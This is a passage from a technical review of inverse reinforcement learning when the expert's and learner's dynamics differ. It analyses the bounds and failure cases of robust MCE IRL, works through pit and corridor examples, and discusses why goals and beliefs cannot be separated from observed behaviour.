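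The inferred reward is less misleading than the policy because it still ranks the bank above the pit. An MCE agent that crosses 90 per cent of the time values crossing ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than jumping. This implies that the bank's reward is only 0.24 per step higher than the pit's, when the true difference is 2. A learner that maximised this inferred reward without the entropy bonus would still always cross, so it would lose no performance.

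That remedy fails if the expert falls more than half the time. At ε = 0.6, the expert still tries to cross, because a 40 per cent chance of reaching the bank is better than none. The learner sees the expert spend more time in the pit than on the bank and infers that the pit is better. Its MCE policy jumps 60 per cent of the time and loses 10.8. The best policy for the inferred reward would always jump and lose 18.

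### Where the bound comes from

When the reward depends only on the state, the occupancies determine a policy's value. The learner's copy has the same occupancies as the expert, so its value in the learner's world equals the expert's value in the expert's world. If the expert had demonstrated in the learner's world instead, the learner would have matched the best policy there. The loss from the mismatch is therefore

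loss = V\*(T^L) − V\*(T^E)

where V\* is the best value that any policy can achieve from the starting distribution. The entropy term has no effect on this loss, which is the same for any algorithm that matches the occupancies exactly.

To bound the difference, follow one policy through a single step in both worlds. The immediate reward is the same, but the value of what comes next can differ for two reasons:

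- The two worlds send the agent to different next states. No state is worth more than |R|max/(1−γ) in size, where |R|max is the largest size of any reward, so this contributes at most γ × d_dyn × |R|max/(1−γ).
- The same next state can have different values in the two worlds. If D is the largest such difference, this contributes at most γD.

So D is at most γ|R|max d_dyn/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives Theorem 1:

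loss ≤ γ |R|max d_dyn / (1−γ)²

The bound is no weaker if the two worlds have different optimal policies. The learner's best policy would lose at most D in value if it were used in the expert's world, and the expert's best policy does at least as well there.

Viano and colleagues also cover an MCE expert, whose policy is not quite optimal. Their bound then has an extra term proportional to √d_dyn/(1−γ)³. In the pit example this term is about 1,100, even though an MCE expert with these rewards would cross almost every time and the loss would hardly change.

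### In what sense the bound is tight

In the pit example, Theorem 1 bounds the loss at 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. This bound is uninformative because the best policy in the learner's world is worth 9 and the worst is worth −9, so no policy could lose more than 18.

Viano and colleagues nevertheless call the bound tight and cite this example as proof. Their appendix gives the loss as 2γε/(1−γ), which equals γ d_dyn/(1−γ). The example therefore confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to d_dyn, but the bound has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ), which would make it 100 times the loss at γ = 0.99.

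The second factor appears when the mismatch affects every step. Suppose that an agent walks along the edge of the pit, earning 1 per step until it falls and −1 per step afterwards. In the expert's world, each step ends in a fall with probability ε. The learner never slips, but it can jump, so it matches the expert by jumping with probability ε at every step. Its loss is

2γε / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γε)]

which approaches the bound as ε becomes small. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 1.65 and the bound is 1.8. Theorem 1 is therefore tight for small errors, but a different example is needed to show it. At ε = 0.1 the loss is 9.5 and the bound is 18, because an agent that falls early has fewer steps on which the mismatch can do further damage.

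Adding a constant to every state's reward also changes the bound, even though it changes no policy's loss. Adding 100, for example, can raise |R|max from 1 to 101. Replacing |R|max with half the gap between the highest and lowest rewards avoids this. The replacement is valid because if one world gives some states more probability than the other world does, it must give other states less.

Rewards in Viano and colleagues' gridworlds run from −100 to 0, so this change would halve the bound. But with γ = 0.99, the bound would still be close to 100,000 for a noise difference of 0.1, while the total returns in their plots are in the hundreds or smaller.

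### Taking the policy back to the expert's world

Viano and colleagues suggest using Theorem 1 to decide how accurate a simulator must be when a learner trains in it to imitate an expert. But the theorem is about the policy's performance in the simulator, and the policy usually has to work in the real world.

If the learner in the pit example uses a simulator that wrongly omits failed crossings, it again chooses to cross 90 per cent of the time. In reality a tenth of those attempts fail, so it reaches the bank only 81 per cent of the time. Its deliberate jumps into the pit add to the accidental falls, so its real value is 5.58, compared with the expert's 7.2.

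The same bound, D, applies to this loss. The learner's value in the simulator equals the expert's value in reality, so the loss is the difference between the learner's value in the simulator and its value in reality. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 1 if the simulator's probability of failure is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true probability.

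### When no policy can match the expert

A learner that matches the expert's occupancies also obtains the expert's value. If the best achievable value is higher under the expert's dynamics than under the learner's, the learner therefore cannot match an optimal expert's occupancies, because it would have to do better than its own best policy.

Reversing the pit example gives this case. The expert now never fails when crossing, so its occupancy of the bank is 0.90. The learner fails 10 per cent of the time when crossing, so its occupancy is at most 0.81. The distance between the dynamics is 0.2, as before.

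Theorem 2 is meant to identify when a match exists. It starts from an accounting rule that every occupancy measure must obey:

ρ(s) − (1−γ)P₀(s) = γ Σ ρ(s') π(a'|s') T^L(s|s',a')

Here P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum runs over all previous states s' and actions a'. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in s, minus the part due to starting there. The right side is the share due to transitions into s, including those from s itself. The learner already has ρ, so the only unknowns are the action probabilities, and the equations are linear in them. Each state has one such equation, plus one requiring its action probabilities to sum to one.

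According to Theorem 2, a matching policy exists if and only if a particular system of linear equations has a solution. The system has a solution exactly when adding its right-hand side as an extra column doesn't increase the rank of its coefficient matrix. A matrix's rank is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others.

The reversed example contradicts the "if" part. Let x be the weight on crossing and y the weight on jumping. The equation for the bank reduces to 0.9x = 1 and the one for the pit to 0.1x + y = 0, so x = 1.11 and y = −0.11. These weights sum to one and satisfy every equation, so the rank condition holds, but no policy can use them as action probabilities because one is greater than 1 and the other is negative.

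Viano and colleagues define a policy as having non-negative probabilities, but their proof of Theorem 2 requires only that the probabilities sum to one. The rank condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It is also weak, because if the expert visits every state and the learner's actions have sufficiently varied effects, the equations have a solution for any set of occupancies, including ones that no policy can produce.

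The matrix in the main text also omits the factor γ from the right side of the accounting rule. Without it, the equations never have a solution, because summing them over all states gives γ on the left and 1 on the right. Restoring γ fixes this, but the corollary that guarantees a match when the matrix has full rank never applies. The accounting equations add up to a combination of the sum-to-one equations, so the matrix never has full rank.

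A correct test also requires every π(a|s) to be at least zero. Checking the equations together with these inequalities is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. In the pit example, a match exists exactly when the learner's crossing is no more likely to fail than the expert's.

### What the algorithm does without a match

MCE IRL still runs when no match exists, but its reward never converges. In the reversed pit example, the learner always spends less time on the bank than the expert, so the algorithm keeps raising the bank's reward and lowering the pit's. The policy gets closer to always crossing, which is the best the learner can do. The same d_dyn of 0.2 therefore causes a performance loss of 1.8 when a match exists and no loss when it doesn't.

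This agrees with Viano and colleagues' gridworld results, in which standard MCE IRL generally performed well if the expert's world was less noisy than the learner's.

Failing to match the expert can also do harm. In the earlier icy corridor, a learner that assumed a slip probability below 0.066 could not fall into the pit as often as the expert did, so it raised the pit's reward without limit. The expert in that example spent more time in a bad state than the learner could, whereas the expert in the reversed pit example spent more time in a good state.

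The appendix to Viano and colleagues' paper gives a separate bound for cases without a match. For standard MCE IRL, the bound includes a term proportional to d_dyn/(1−γ)⁴, which comes to about 6,100 in the reversed example. The proof is also questionable, because it uses a lemma about two policies planned for the same reward under different dynamics, but applies it to one policy planned for the true reward and another planned for the inferred one.

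### Approximate matching

Robots often cannot exactly match the experts they learn from. Many learning methods in robotics compare transitions from one state to the next instead of single states, as *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* does. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of such methods, warns that a learner with different dynamics may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions.

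In adversarial imitation, a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's transitions from the expert's, and the learner earns reward for transitions that resemble the expert's. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that if the learner cannot produce the expert's transitions, the discriminator can become perfectly accurate, and the learner then gets no useful indication of which attempts were better. The paper proposes replacing the expert's next state with a nearby one that the learner can reach in one step.

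*Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) instead measures the mismatch by how far probability would have to move between states to turn one occupancy measure into the other, so differences between nearby states count for less than differences between distant ones. In one test the expert was a simulated ant with an amputated leg, and in another it was a running robot with a much shorter torso than the learner's. The method was generally more robust than three alternatives.

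*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) reports that standard imitation methods lost performance when the expert and learner faced different dynamics, while the paper's own method, which ignores the expert's actions, was particularly effective.

These methods help when an exact match is impossible, but they don't address the loss in the original pit example. There, the learner can match the expert's occupancy exactly, but only by jumping 10 per cent of the time, whichever distance measure is used. Comparing transitions gives the same result, because one in ten of the expert's moves from the start also ends in the pit. A learner that matches better will come closer to this policy and lose more.

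### Inferring the reward under the expert's dynamics

The learner can avoid copying the expert's accidents only if it can recognize them as accidents. Viano and colleagues consider a two-stage method that infers the reward under one transition model and then plans under T^L. If the first stage uses T^E, failed crossings explain all the time the expert spends in the pit. The learner therefore infers a strong preference for the bank. It then always crosses under its own dynamics and loses no performance.

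The bound for this method is at least twice the bound in Theorem 1, or 36 in this example, although the method does better than direct matching. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to which method to use.

In practice, the learner does not have T^E. It could try several candidate models, but the occupancies alone don't identify the right one, because each candidate that permits a match can explain them perfectly with its own reward. For example, the expert's time in the pit could reflect a mild preference for the bank under a model in which crossing never fails, or bad luck under one in which it fails 10 per cent of the time. Viano and colleagues therefore train the learner against a set of possible models.

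## Training against the worst plausible dynamics

In the original pit example, the learner copied the expert's accidental falls by jumping in on purpose. Viano and colleagues try to prevent this by adding an opponent during training that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. These moves can then account for the expert's time in the pit, so the learner's own policy doesn't have to. The idea comes from robust reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the dynamics are uncertain.

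### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set, which contains every model that might be true. A policy's value is its worst result under any model in the set.

Suppose an engineer estimates the slip probability on the short way past the pit at 0.05, but it could be as high as 0.10. With a pit penalty of 5, the short way is worth 0.70 at the estimate and 0.40 in the worst case. The detour is worth 0.50. An ordinary planner takes the short way and a robust planner takes the detour. Compared with the ordinary planner, the robust planner loses 0.20 per trip if the estimate is right and gains 0.10 if the worst case is.

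The robust Bellman equation puts this pessimism into every step:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The minimum is over the next-state distributions P in the set for that state and action. Banerjee and Tsukamoto use the common assumption, known as rectangularity, that each state and action has its own separate set. With this assumption, ordinary dynamic programming can find the robust values if the sets are known. But the worst case may combine conditions that never occur together. For example, the ice in the worst case can be slippery beside the pit and dry wherever a slide would help, even if a single temperature determines how slippery the whole corridor is.

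For contamination, the minimum has a simple form. Let α be the weight on the nominal model, so 1−α is the weight that earlier sections called ε. The worst next value is then

α × (average V under the nominal model) + (1−α) × (lowest V of any state)

The second part is the same for every state and action, so it can't change which action is best. Planning against arbitrary contamination therefore only lowers the discount factor from γ to αγ, which is the same as planning with a shorter horizon. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted by 0.32 instead of 0.90. The planner has no extra reason to stay away from the edge of the pit, because the imagined disaster is equally likely everywhere.

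### An opponent in the learner's world

In ordinary robust reinforcement learning, the uncertain world is the one where the agent will act. In the problem that Viano and colleagues study, the learner knows its own dynamics, T^L, and the uncertain world is the expert's. They treat the expert's dynamics as a disturbed version of T^L. The learner has to match the expert's occupancies under the worst model in the set

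{αT^L + (1−α)T̄}

where T̄ can be any dynamics at all. Searching over every T̄ directly would require access to worlds other than the learner's. They avoid this by giving control to an opponent with probability 1−α at each step, while the dynamics stay at T^L. The resulting algorithm, robust MCE IRL, extends the standard one:

1. Choose the opponent's strength, 1−α, and guess a reward for each state.
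2. Plan for both players. The player wants high reward and, as in standard MCE IRL, gets a bonus for the entropy of its own choices. The opponent wants the player's total to be low and gets no bonus.
3. Run the combined policy, απ_player + (1−α)π_opponent, in the learner's world and work out its occupancies.
4. Compare them with the expert's occupancies and adjust the reward as in standard MCE IRL. Return to step 2 until the gap is negligible.
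5. Discard the opponent and keep the player's policy.

Step 2 solves a two-player game. For player action a and opponent action b,

Q(s,a,b) = r(s) + γ Σ [αT^L(s'|s,a) + (1−α)T^L(s'|s,b)] V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp(min Q(s,a,b))

The sum in the second line is over the player's actions, and the minimum is over the opponent's actions. The player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(min Q), and the opponent always picks the most damaging action. With α = 1, the opponent never acts, and the algorithm is standard MCE IRL.

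Training against an opponent is useful even though the learner's dynamics are already known and the opponent won't be there later. The opponent's main use is in step 3, where it provides a second explanation for the time the expert spends in bad states. Standard MCE IRL can explain that time only as the expert's choice.

### The opponent is weaker than a change of dynamics

The opponent can only use moves available in the learner's environment. If no action leads from a square into the pit, the opponent can't cause a fall from that square, but an arbitrary T̄ could. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the player's value against the opponent is at least as high as its value against the worst model in the full set. A policy that does well in the game may therefore do worse under some model in the set.

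They also bound the difference between the two values. The bound depends on the distance between the worst model in the full set and the worst model the opponent can imitate, multiplied by a factor that can reach 1/(1−γ)⁴. When the distance is not small, the factor drops to 1/(1−γ)³, which is still a million at γ = 0.99.

However, training against the weaker opponent has an advantage, because the danger depends on where the agent is. Suppose an agent walks ten squares along the edge of the pit, and the opponent takes over with probability 0.1 at each step. The opponent can push the agent in from any of these squares, so the agent survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If the agent walks one row further from the edge, the opponent needs two turns before the agent can step back. The agent therefore learns to stay away from the edge, which it would not learn from arbitrary contamination.

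The two versions can also differ in whether a match exists. In the three-state pit example, no action leaves the bank, so an opponent limited to existing moves cannot dislodge an agent that has reached it. With the full set and α = 0.9, under the worst model the agent would have a 10 per cent chance of falling off the bank at every step. The agent could then spend at most 0.43 of its time on the bank, compared with the expert's 0.81, so no reward would produce a match.

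### Which worlds the set contains

The mixture set can be smaller than the set of all models within a distance d_dyn of 2(1−α) from T^L, although Viano and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. For example, if an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5 under T^L and α = 0.9, the mixture set allows probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, while models within a distance of 0.2 can have probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6.

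This affects the choice of α. Viano and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains the expert's dynamics, which they calculate by setting 1−α to half of d_dyn. If the expert's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives α = 0.9, but the set doesn't contain those dynamics until α falls to 0.8.

The discrepancy is larger when the expert's world is less noisy than the learner's. In these gridworlds, noise can send the agent to any square. If the learner's noise level is 0.10 and the expert's is 0.05, the formula gives α ≈ 0.95. But the mixture must keep a fraction α of the learner's noise, so it can match the expert's world only if α is at most 0.5. If the expert's world has no noise, α must be 0, and the mixture then includes none of the learner's own dynamics.

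The formula works well when the expert's world is noisier. With noise levels of 0.05 for the learner and 0.15 for the expert, it gives 0.90, while the mixture needs about 0.895 on a large grid. But the restricted opponent can't reproduce the expert's world in either case. Every combination of moves in the learner's world has the learner's noise level, so the opponent can only approximate more or less noise by making bad moves.

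### How the opponent closes the gap in the pit example

In the three-state example, the expert's crossings fail with probability ε = 0.1 and the learner's never fail. With γ = 0.9, standard MCE IRL loses 1.8.

Now add the opponent, who jumps whenever it takes control. The bank is reached only when the player has control and chooses to cross, so a match requires

α × (player's probability of crossing) = 1 − ε = 0.9

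When α is smaller, the opponent causes a larger share of the falls and the player crosses more often. The last column shows how much more reward per step the learner assigns to the bank than to the pit. The true difference is 2.

| α | Player crosses | Loss after removing the opponent | Inferred difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 94.7% | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.92 | 97.8% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
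| 0.90 | 100% | 0 | No finite value |

When α = 1 − ε, the opponent jumps exactly as often as the expert slips, so the opponent's jumps account for all the falls and the player's policy doesn't have to. This is Theorem 4 of Viano and colleagues. Since d_dyn is 2ε here, they also get from it their rule of setting 1 − α to half of d_dyn.

The result is about the policy, not the reward. An MCE player crosses every time only if the bank's advantage is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the perfect policy while the reward it infers keeps growing. The inferred difference passes through the true value of 2 only when α is extremely close to 0.90, and nothing distinguishes that point from the others.

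The opponent also doesn't help the learner tell accidents from choices. If the expert had jumped into the pit on purpose 10 per cent of the time, a learner with α = 0.90 would still infer that the expert never wanted to be there.

### Why the general bound gets worse

For the general case, Viano and colleagues prove Theorem 3, which assumes that the combined policy can match the expert:

loss ≤ |R|max [γ d_dyn + 2(1−α)] / (1−γ)²

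Theorem 1, the bound for standard MCE IRL, is the robust method's bound without the second term. Viano and colleagues note that the robust bound is worse. In the pit example with α = 0.90, the bound is 38 for the robust method and 18 for the standard one, although the actual losses are 0 and 1.8. The robust bound is smallest when there is no opponent, so it can't be used to choose α.

The proof loses the benefit of the opponent when it takes absolute values. The combined policy matches the expert's occupancies, so its value in the learner's world equals the expert's value in the expert's world. Discarding the opponent then changes this value by some amount G. The exact loss is

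loss = V\*(T^L) − V\*(T^E) − G

The first two terms are the loss of standard MCE IRL, which is 1.8 in the pit example. Removing the opponent raises the learner's value by the same amount, so the loss is zero. The proof instead adds the maximum sizes of the two changes, as if removing the opponent might lower the learner's value.

### When the opponent makes things worse

Removing the opponent can lower the true value, because the opponent chooses the moves that are worst under the inferred reward. If that reward has the wrong sign, those moves are good under the true reward.

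In the icy corridor example from an earlier section, the expert slips with probability 0.2 and the learner with probability 0.1. A standard matching learner then takes the short way on 66 per cent of walks and gives the pit a reward of about +2.8 instead of −5.

The two slip probabilities give a d_dyn of 0.2, so the recommended opponent takes control 10 per cent of the time. Since the learner has inferred that the short way is attractive, the opponent takes the detour. To compensate, the player has to go short even more often, on 74 per cent of the walks it controls. The inferred reward for the pit rises to about +7.5, and the true loss in the learner's world rises slightly, from 0.066 to 0.074 per walk. There is no other solution with this α, because the player would have to go short more than half the time even if the opponent always went short too.

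The direction of the opponent's moves can also depend on the initial reward. Suppose crossings in the expert's version of the three-state world fail 60 per cent of the time, so the expert spends more time in the pit than on the bank. The α recommended under Theorem 4 is 0.4. If the initial reward is slightly higher for the bank than for the pit, the opponent jumps, the bank's inferred reward keeps rising and the player learns to cross every time, which has no loss. If the initial reward is slightly higher for the pit, the opponent crosses. The combined policy then reaches the bank more often than the expert did, so the algorithm lowers the bank's reward further and the player learns to jump every time, which has a loss of 18, the most possible.

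Viano and colleagues argue that the robust problem has a unique solution because the ordinary matching problem has one for each fixed model that permits a match. But the opponent changes its moves as the reward changes, so the model the algorithm faces isn't fixed. According to their proof of Theorem 4, the opponent heads for the state with the lower demonstrated occupancy. That state is the pit when ε is below one half and the bank when ε is above one half, the case where the algorithm can go wrong.

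### The gridworld experiments

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm in four gridworlds and in Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects. In each environment, they tested all 15 combinations of expert noise (0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20) and learner noise (0, 0.05 and 0.10).

In the gridworlds, the learner could choose a separate reward for every square. In Objectworld, a neural network represented the reward. The true reward there depends on the distance to the objects. It is −2 for a square within three squares of a blue object, unless the square is also within two squares of a green one, when it is 0. It is −1 for all other squares. Each object also has an inner colour, which the learner has to ignore because it has no effect on the reward.

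For each combination, they compared standard MCE IRL, the robust version with α set to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, and a policy planned with the true reward. They scored every policy by its true reward in the learner's world. As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, standard MCE IRL performed worse, while the robust version stayed fairly stable and often came close to the policy planned with the true reward.

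The main plots show the robust algorithm only with its best-performing α. A practitioner can't choose α this way, because it requires scoring the policies with the true reward, which the learner is trying to infer. The plots therefore show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen opponent. Viano and colleagues also plot the results for individual values of α, which give a fairer picture.

The robust version did slightly worse than standard MCE IRL in some cases where the expert's world had little noise. Viano and colleagues attribute this to the conservatism of robust training. When noise rarely disrupts the expert's actions, the opponent is hardly needed to account for the expert's behavior, but the player still has to plan around the opponent's interference.

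In another gridworld, the reward had only three parameters. Two kinds of danger carried penalties of 2 and 6, and every step before the end carried a penalty of 1. The robust version again had a significant advantage. This test is useful because a learner with three parameters has much less freedom to imitate the effect of noise than one that can adjust the reward of each square separately.

### Choosing the opponent's strength

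In a separate experiment, lowering α let the learner tolerate a larger mismatch in noise. With learner noise at 0.05, the performance of standard MCE IRL fell roughly linearly as the expert's noise moved away from this level. With α = 0.95, performance began to decline only once the expert's noise passed 0.10, and with α = 0.90 only once it passed 0.15. The rule based on d_dyn would give thresholds close to these.

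When the expert's noise was within 0.05 of the learner's, training against the stronger opponent (α = 0.90) gave worse results than training against the weaker one (α = 0.95), because the weaker opponent was already sufficient. Too strong an opponent distorts the player's plan, while some of the expert's accidents go unexplained if the opponent is too weak. Viano and colleagues describe the harm from overestimating the opponent's strength as slight, so underestimating it was the worse error in these experiments.

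When the expert's world was less noisy than the learner's, the robust version generally performed well, but so did standard MCE IRL, which has no opponent. The distance d_dyn doesn't indicate which world is noisier, so a learner given only the distance might add an unnecessary opponent.

Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the expert's dynamics first and then setting α from the estimated distance. This use of the robust method still requires an estimate of the dynamics, but it protects against errors in that estimate. Banerjee and Tsukamoto avoid the problem by assuming the contamination weight is known.

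The appendix to Viano and colleagues' paper gives another rule for cases where the learner can't match the expert:

α = min(1, 1 − d_dyn(T^E, T^L)/4 + d_dyn(T\*, T^E)/4)

Here T\* is the worst-case choice of T̄. Under the rule, the learner trains against an opponent only if the expert's world is closer to the worst case than to the learner's world, which is rarely true. In the reversed pit example, where the expert never falls and the learner sometimes does, T\* sends every crossing into the pit, so it is at the maximum distance of 2 from the expert's world and the rule gives α = 1. The derivation also treats T\* and the learner's policy as fixed, although both can change with α.

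### A continuous test

Viano and colleagues also tested a version for continuous states and actions, where the planner can't list every possibility. They replaced MCE IRL with a related method, relative entropy IRL, which compares sampled trajectories by their features. The player and the opponent improved their policies by trial and error, using policy gradients.

In the test environment, GaussianGrid, the agent has to cross a plane from one corner to the opposite one without passing too close to a region of very low reward at the centre. With probability ε, the environment replaces the agent's action with a move of 0.1 units towards the centre. Viano and colleagues used the same noise levels as in the gridworlds and averaged the results over five random seeds. The robust version outperformed the standard one.

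This environment suits the method particularly well because its noise behaves much like the opponent. Both take control at random and push the agent towards the worst region, although the opponent's push is weaker because it is limited to the agent's own actions, which move the agent at most 0.07 units per step. The gridworlds are a harder test of the approximation because the opponent can't reproduce noise that sends the agent to a distant square.

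None of these experiments measured the accuracy of the inferred reward. They show that the player's policy can earn more true reward in the learner's world, which is what imitation requires. They provide little evidence about preference elicitation, and in the corridor the opponent can push an inferred reward further from the truth.

### One cost for many machines

Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, seek robustness by looking for a single cost function that works well on average across many versions of a machine, rather than planning for the worst one.

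Their machines are linear systems. The state x is a list of numbers, such as deviations from a target, and the next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the control input. The expert minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, where the matrix Q sets the penalty on deviations and R sets the penalty on control. The expert's best control is u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix, so the next state is (A + BK)x. The learner tries to reproduce A + BK, called the closed-loop matrix, on a machine with different dynamics.

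Nguyen and Dao show with a simple example that a controller can stabilise a system without being optimal for any cost of the expert's form. They therefore add a term, 2xᵀNᵀu, that depends on both the state and the control, and prove that every stabilising controller is then optimal for some cost. This solves the imitation problem but makes the inferred cost less informative about the expert's goals, because such a cost exists whatever the controller's designer wanted.

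The demonstration uses a simulated power system with three deviations, in valve position, mechanical power and frequency. The expert gives each a weight of 1. On one altered version of the system, the learner reproduced the expert's behaviour almost perfectly, and its closed-loop matrix differed from the expert's by less than one part in a million. An earlier method without the extra term gave a difference of 3.4. But the learner's cost was quite different from the expert's, with inferred weights of 3.1, 1.9 and 0.6 on the three deviations and a large extra term.

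For the robust design, they assume a known distribution of perturbed systems, in which A becomes A + BD for a random matrix D. This has the same effect as adding Dx to the control input. Like the opponent in Viano and colleagues' work, the perturbation can affect the system only in ways that the controls already can.

The algorithm draws a batch of perturbations and finds the best controller for each perturbed system under the current cost. It then adjusts the cost to reduce the average squared difference between the resulting closed-loop matrices and the expert's. In the power-system test, each batch had 526 perturbations, and the cost settled after about 6,000 updates.

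Nguyen and Dao compared the resulting robust controller with one based on the expert's true cost. Under perturbations of the size used in training, the robust controller's trajectories varied less but had a slightly larger average error. When the perturbations were 2.5 and 5.5 times as large, the two controllers' average errors were comparable, and the robust controller's trajectories still varied less.

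Averaging over perturbations is less cautious than training against the worst case, because a rare perturbation can do serious damage without changing the average much. Averaging also requires more information. Nguyen and Dao need the probability of each perturbation, while Viano and colleagues need to know only roughly how far the expert's dynamics could be from the learner's.

The method optimises how consistently the controller's trajectories resemble the expert's, rather than the expert's true cost. The robust cost gives the three deviations weights of 3.1, 1.2 and 7.5, whereas the expert gives each a weight of 1. If the engineer recomputes the controller for each perturbed system, as the design problem specifies, the controller based on the true cost achieves the lowest possible true cost on every system. The robust controller's true cost is therefore at least as high, even if its trajectories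 resemble the expert's more consistently.

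## Inferring what the expert believed about the dynamics

Robust training prepares the learner for many transition models but does not identify the one the expert believed. When the expert's model is wrong, the learner can instead try to infer it together with the reward. This is difficult because a different belief can change behaviour in exactly the same way as a different reward.

### Choices and outcomes as separate evidence

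Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, formulate the problem with three unknowns: the reward r, the true dynamics T, and the dynamics the expert believes in, written here as B(s'|s,a). The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

log P(data) = Σ log π(a|s; r, B) + Σ log T(s'|s,a) + constant

The sums run over the recorded steps, and the constant accounts for the starting states. The policy π comes from the soft Bellman equations with B in place of T.

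The first sum contains r and B but not T, and the second contains only T. The expert's choices are therefore evidence about the reward and the belief, while the outcomes are evidence about the true dynamics. In the simplified corridor, if the expert takes the short route on 332 of 1,000 walks and falls 66 times, we can estimate the true slip probability at about 0.20, give or take 0.02.

This separation assumes that the belief stays fixed. An expert who learns from its falls would gradually form a more accurate belief. Reddy and colleagues make the same assumption and consider it reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control.

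As in the error formula, the belief affects the expert's choices only through the difference in value between the outcomes. If the goal and the pit were equally good, the choices would contain no information about the believed slip probability.

Cognitive scientists study a similar problem under the name Bayesian theory of mind. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a simulated observer lists every combination of a goal and an initial state of the world. After each action, it multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of that action given that combination. The model covers the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, not about how actions work, and assumes those beliefs are correct, so it doesn't address an expert who is wrong about the ice.

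### One choice frequency, many beliefs

Let p̂ now be the slip probability that the learner attributes to the expert. As before, an expert who takes the short way 33 per cent of the time fits every pair with

p̂(1 + ĉ) = 1.2

The expert may expect not to slip on the ice and care a lot about avoiding the pit, or may expect to slip and care much less about the pit. Watching more walks doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

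The expert's choices rule out some rewards. Since p̂ cannot exceed 1, ĉ must be at least 0.2, so the expert cannot like the pit. This assumes we know the values of the goal and the detour, and the choices set no upper limit on the penalty.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. Take any reward r and belief B that explain the expert, and any other belief B'. The reward

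r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [B(s'|s,a) − B'(s'|s,a)] V(s')

then explains the expert equally well. This is the earlier error formula, with two candidate beliefs in place of the true and assumed dynamics. Without further assumptions, joint estimation therefore cannot identify the reward.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it is not enough to add the assumption of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits.

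Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward together explain a person if the planner, applied to that reward, produces the person's policy. They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy and the true dynamics, so that limited data is not a problem.

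Every reward is then compatible with the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that policy. A machine meant to serve the person therefore has no useful guarantee, because whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that three contrived explanations are among the simplest available:

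- The planner always produces the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the previous one.

The proof shows that no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because applying an explanation's planner to its reward yields the policy in one short step. The three contrived explanations are also not much more complex than the policy, because a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of them.

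A second result is that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. If we take a sensible explanation of the person's behaviour, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that such an explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Even if the conjecture were false, the sensible explanation would only tie with the contrived ones, so simplicity would still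 not single it out.

### What the argument leaves open

A planner can contain more than false beliefs about the dynamics. If the learner assumes that the expert is an MCE planner apart from those beliefs, it can rule out the first contrived explanation, zero reward, whenever the expert consistently prefers some actions over others. An MCE planner with zero reward would choose at random regardless of its beliefs.

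A version of the second explanation still fits the observed behavior. The reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) gives every state a value of exactly 0, so it produces the observed policy wherever the expert thinks its actions lead. Opposite rewards can also explain the same behavior. An expert who always steps left may want something on the left, or may want something on the right and believe that the controls are reversed.

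Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which goals and beliefs are confounded in this way. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite rewards.

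They point out that the two versions of Alice run different algorithms, so an observer who knows what the parts of each algorithm mean could tell the versions apart by inspecting how she decides. If Alice is human, the observer could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Her belief is then not in doubt, so her choice reveals her goal.

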